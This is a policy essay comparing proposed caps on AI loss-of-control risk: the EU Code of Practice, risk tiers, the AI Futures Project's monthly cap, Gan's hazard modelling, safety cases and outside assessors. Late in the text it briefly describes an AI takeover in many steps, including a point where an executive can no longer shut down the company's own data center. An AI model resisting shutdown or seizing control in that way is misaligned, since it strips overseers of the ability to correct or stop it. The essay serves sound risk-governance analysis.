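*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* suggests that regulators could allow general AI models whose risk of a loss of control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year. It calls this the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors, although the American goal for core damage is five times looser. One hundred such models, used for ten years with independent risks, would have a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of control. That is far below most forecasts for an AI race, but it would grow with the number of models.

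The Future of Life Institute has proposed tiers of rules for AI systems. For systems that are strong in two of three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence), the company would need national authorities to approve its assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and leave a margin for uncertainty in their tests and safeguards. They must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they go ahead. If it is not, they must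 act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

The code lets a company estimate probabilities or define its tiers by capabilities alone. Using capabilities alone avoids false precision, but it makes the risks from several companies hard to add up, because "acceptable" could mean one chance in a million at one company and one in a hundred at another.

| Rule | What it limits | Who judges | Does it limit the total? |
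|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Each model | The company, with oversight by the EU's AI Office | No |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Each sufficiently strong system | National authorities, based on the company's assessment | No |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Each company, each month | Outside assessors | Only if the number of companies and months is limited |
| Budget for cumulative hazard | All companies over a whole period | Outside assessors | Yes |

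### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could, for example, limit each frontier company to a 1 percent existential risk per month, the figure used in the worked example. The cap might have to be higher than 1 percent late in the race, because the early months would probably be safer than average.

Since the cap applies to each company, the total probability depends on how many companies there are. With a fourth company, it would rise from about 42 to 51 percent over 18 months. A company could also split itself in two and get twice the allowance, unless the rules prevented it.

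The AI Futures Project presents the cap as the most ambitious of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A less drastic rule would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The government could also bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

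A well-run cap has an advantage over these other rules because it rewards safety instead of slowness. A company could meet the cap by adopting a safer design that needed ten times as much computing power, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, even if it kept developing new ones.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, so Gan allows each stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late. This gives the labs at most 30 months to finish an 18-month race. The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent per company. At full speed, the labs would exceed it from month 13.

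The cap requires a certain amount of safety knowledge by the end of the race. Gan calculates it in three steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap.
2. Safety research would have to halve this hazard nearly six times. If the labs used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months.
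3. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the labs would need more than 30 months, so no policy could keep both promises.

In practice, the labs also need computing power for development. Gan shows that they could keep both promises by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then developing on the original schedule with a smaller share of their growing computing power. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is the 8 percent mentioned earlier, instead of 75 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

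Customers would receive no AI services from the labs for 30 months, which accounts for the 13 percent loss in value over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses under the cap.

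The monthly cap alone doesn't guarantee a low probability of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for 30 months, the probability would be about 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The probability is much lower under his policy because the hazard is far below the cap most of the time.

Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total probability directly. But the three labs in the worked example would use up a total limit of 5 percent in less than two months. After that, they would have to stop or become much safer. If no catastrophe had happened, the labs could argue that the next month was no more dangerous than the first, and ask for a new budget. A regulator who agreed every time would be back to limiting each month separately.

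### Limiting what nobody can measure

The main objection to a cap on risk is that nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe, and a period without one would do little to show whether a regulator's estimates were right.

Weil acknowledges that his proposal faces the same difficulty, which he calls a "formidable epistemic challenge" in an article that the Institute for Law & AI republished. He replies that the difficulty is not unique to liability. He is right that any rule that tries to match its strictness to the risk faces it, but his reply does not help a court or regulator decide which number to use.

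One response is to require companies to make a safety case, which sets out evidence and argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for preventing human extinction from AI, would have required companies to show this before critical experiments, alongside a global cap on computing power. A company that could not make a convincing case would have to wait, so it would no longer benefit from uncertainty. But the argument could contain an unnoticed mistake, as the physicists' prediction for Castle Bravo did.

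The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside organizations, with the same access to a company's systems as an employee, estimate the company's risk for a future period. The regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates. How the regulator combined them could decide whether a company met a cap. If three assessors estimated a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent, the equally weighted average would be about 1.9 percent, which breaks a 1 percent cap, but the median would meet it.

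Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. An AI takeover could happen in many steps, and by the time a billion people had died it would be too late for governments to act. The AI Futures Project prefers an earlier threshold, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data center, but admits that this threshold is somewhat vague and harder to agree on. It also warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

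Limits on computing power or speed avoid some of these problems, because auditors can check how a company uses its chips without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a rule of this kind that would take effect only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The rule would then give companies a reason to move resources from that research to other uses, such as serving customers. Someone would still have to decide where the threshold should be.

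Labs can also follow such rules exactly while the risk goes up. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing in his scenario, strict limits on computing power for AI research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the labs would spend longer with dangerous models. Requiring them to use older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because the labs' computing power would keep growing and they would then move through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that this last result could reverse if faster development were disproportionately dangerous.

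Under a cap on risk, labs would have to wait longer if safety research proved less productive than expected. In Gan's scenario, the required delay would rise from 12 months to 25 if safety research were half as productive as he assumes, and to 52 if it were a quarter as productive. With a rival a year behind, a government might drop the cap before the delay ended. The choice is therefore between a rule that puts a predictable burden on the labs but has an uncertain effect on risk, and a cap that would limit the risk, if the assessors were right, without anyone knowing in advance how much it would burden the labs.

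The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simple rules and working toward the cap as regulators gain experience. It wants companies to begin by reserving 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for published safety research, and to prepare now to have outside auditors work within them. The White House Accord already calls for outside auditors but gives them no limit on risk or speed to enforce.
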